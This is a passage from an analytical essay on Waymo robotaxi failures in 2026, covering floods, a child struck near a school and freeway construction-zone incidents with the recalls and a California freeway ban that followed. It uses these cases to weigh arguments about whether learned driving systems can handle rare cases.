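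Waymo sent its fleet an update to get through such junctions more decisively, revised its emergency procedures, and changed its training for police and firefighters. Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could bring down the phone network as well as the power, and a lost connection alone stalled ten driverless cars in 2023.

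### Flood water and a child near a school

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo approached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway.

Floods, like parades, are rare but were bound to turn up eventually. The car registered the water but responded wrongly, so perception was not the main problem. A distance sensor can't always tell a shallow puddle from a deep flood, because both can have the same flat surface. People make this mistake too, and often drown in cars they have driven into flood water.

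Waymo recalled 3,791 cars but didn't yet have a way to make them handle floods. In the meantime, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. In May it paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

In Santa Monica that January, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school, and a Waymo hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14.

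It is not unusual for a child to run out near a school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the other children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A human driver might slow down before any child appears, anticipating that one could run out. Faster braking can't fully replace that anticipation, although plenty of human drivers don't show it either.

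### Roadworks on the freeway

The most persistent failures began after Waymo expanded to freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

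According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the recall that followed, the system sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. Cones, signs and fast traffic are all familiar, so the system seems to have failed on new combinations of familiar things, though the filing doesn't describe what it was trained on.

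Waymo stopped freeway service again. It updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars deliberately holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company suspended freeway trips in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo can return once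 it shows that its corrections work.

This is strong evidence for the part of Marcus's argument about persistence. Construction zones are a familiar hazard, and Waymo knew about the problem, had recordings of the failures and worked on it for months, but still didn't fix it reliably. One likely reason is that cones, barriers, trucks and workers can be arranged in endless ways, so fixes for the arrangements that caused trouble in May did not cover those in November.

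### How the cars cope with rare cases

These cars have few serious crashes despite the many ways they can fail, because they don't depend on a single network trained on recordings.

Detailed maps give the car the locations of lanes, signs and traffic lights in advance, so it doesn't have to work everything out from its sensor data. Waymo can also use the map to keep cars off roads they can't handle. But a map goes out of date when workers put out cones or a storm floods an underpass, and unusual cases tend to arise at those times.

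The cars use cameras to capture colours and signs, radar to measure speed, and lidar to measure distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. An echo from an object 60 metres away returns in 0.4 millionths of a second, and the system can calculate the distance without knowing what the object is. Lidar can therefore detect the overturned trailer even if the system doesn't recognise it, although software still has to decide whether the echo comes from a trailer or a cloud of steam.

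Hand-written rules and priorities work alongside the learned parts of Waymo's system. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo and formerly its head of research, said in 2021 that getting machine learning to reliably handle cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem. Waymo had therefore designed its system to combine learning with expert knowledge. The company doesn't publish enough to show how much of the driving now comes from each.

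Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes a user can move through. Engineers can describe a scene in words or change its layout, and the simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road, scenes its cars had probably never recorded.

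The simulator can draw on what Genie 3 learned from vast amounts of video, so it isn't limited to what the fleet has recorded. But it may misrepresent details that matter to a car, such as how deep water reflects a laser, and engineers still have to decide what to simulate. Waymo's cars later failed at floods and traffic cones, which are much easier to anticipate than an elephant. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the simulated scenes help without a comparison of cars trained with and without them.

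Finally, **remote staff** give information or advice when a car requests help, but the car still does the driving. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, a person can understand the scene from a distance, and there are enough staff to reply in time. The seven cars that drove between the cones may not have detected that they needed help, the Austin car got a wrong answer from remote staff, and the power cut led to more requests than staff could answer in time.

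### Data, hybrid design or human backup?

Marcus can fairly claim Waymo's approach as support for the fourth step of his argument, that data alone doesn't make a system reliable. Waymo, which has the best safety record in this field, chose to supplement its data with maps, rules, extra sensors and people, and Anguelov gave much the same reason as Marcus.

But the case for the fifth step is weaker. Marcus wants systems that reason from abstract knowledge, and most of the additions do less than that. Lidar measures distance, and map restrictions keep the car off difficult roads. Remote staff do reason, but they're people. The school-bus fault also shows that explicit rules cause their own failures when they conflict, which resembles the brittleness Marcus suspected in CYC.

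Supporters of data also have a good argument, because Waymo's record improved as its fleet drove more miles, and the fleet encounters odd events much faster than a person does. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. But Waymo was also improving its software and sensors during those years, so the trend can't show what the data contributed.

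Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, has described progress as a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90 to 99 per cent reliability, then to 99.9 per cent and so on, takes the same amount of work. If he's right, engineers do much better than a system that only learns from new cases as they arrive. Even with a long tail of the milder sort, where the exponent is 2, such a system would need 100 times as much data for each extra nine. Deliberate work on known weaknesses would explain the difference. Karpathy was giving his impression from experience, though, and in the same 2025 interview he said that self-driving was nowhere near finished.

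Comparing Tesla with Waymo could help separate the explanations. Tesla relies on cameras and on an enormous amount of driving data from its customers' cars, so its approach depends more on data. But the IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage. Even with that information, a difference between Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates would be hard to interpret because the companies differ in so many other ways.

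Human backup is the least visible part of the record. Crash statistics don't count how often a car requested help, or what would have happened without it. Remote staff can't be responsible for split-second braking, since they couldn't respond in time. They probably matter most when a car has stopped and its software can't determine how to proceed, which affects traffic flow more than injury rates.

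### Safer on average, wrong on easy cases

The low injury rate and the construction-zone failures look contradictory only if safety and handling unusual cases are the same thing. A driver's injury rate adds up many kinds of situation:

injury rate = sum over all situations of (how often it occurs × how often the driver fails × how often a failure injures someone)

Suppose people cause 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, nearly all in ordinary traffic. A machine causes 0.6 in ordinary traffic, because it doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone. Once every million miles it meets unusual roadworks, fails half the time, and injures someone in one failure out of ten. That adds 0.05, for a total of 0.65. Overall, the machine causes a sixth as many injury crashes as people do, even though it fails half the time in a situation that people almost always handle correctly.

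These numbers are invented, but they show why Waymo's record doesn't refute the weak reading of Marcus's argument, that nobody can rely on learned systems in unfamiliar cases. Most human crashes come from lapses in familiar situations, so a machine can prevent most crashes without handling unfamiliar situations well. The record does refute any claim that a car must solve edge cases before it can be safer than a human driver.

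The average also leaves out failures that happen to hurt nobody. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the original school-bus fault and no collisions, so that fault added nothing to its injury rate. The cars may have been able to avoid a child anyway, as the company suggests when it says their sensors still worked fully. The lack of collisions could also be partly luck, and a larger fleet will have more chances to hit someone.

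The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. If a fleet is very safe for passengers but tends to drive into construction zones, the danger falls on road workers. Driverless cars' mistakes can also be more alike than human drivers' mistakes. When one person misreads a set of cones, other drivers usually don't, but seven Waymo cars went wrong in the same way on the same day because they had the same software. On the other hand, one update can correct every car, which isn't possible with human drivers.

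California's regulators have in effect judged average safety separately from particular failures. When they banned Waymo from freeways, they still let it carry passengers on city streets.
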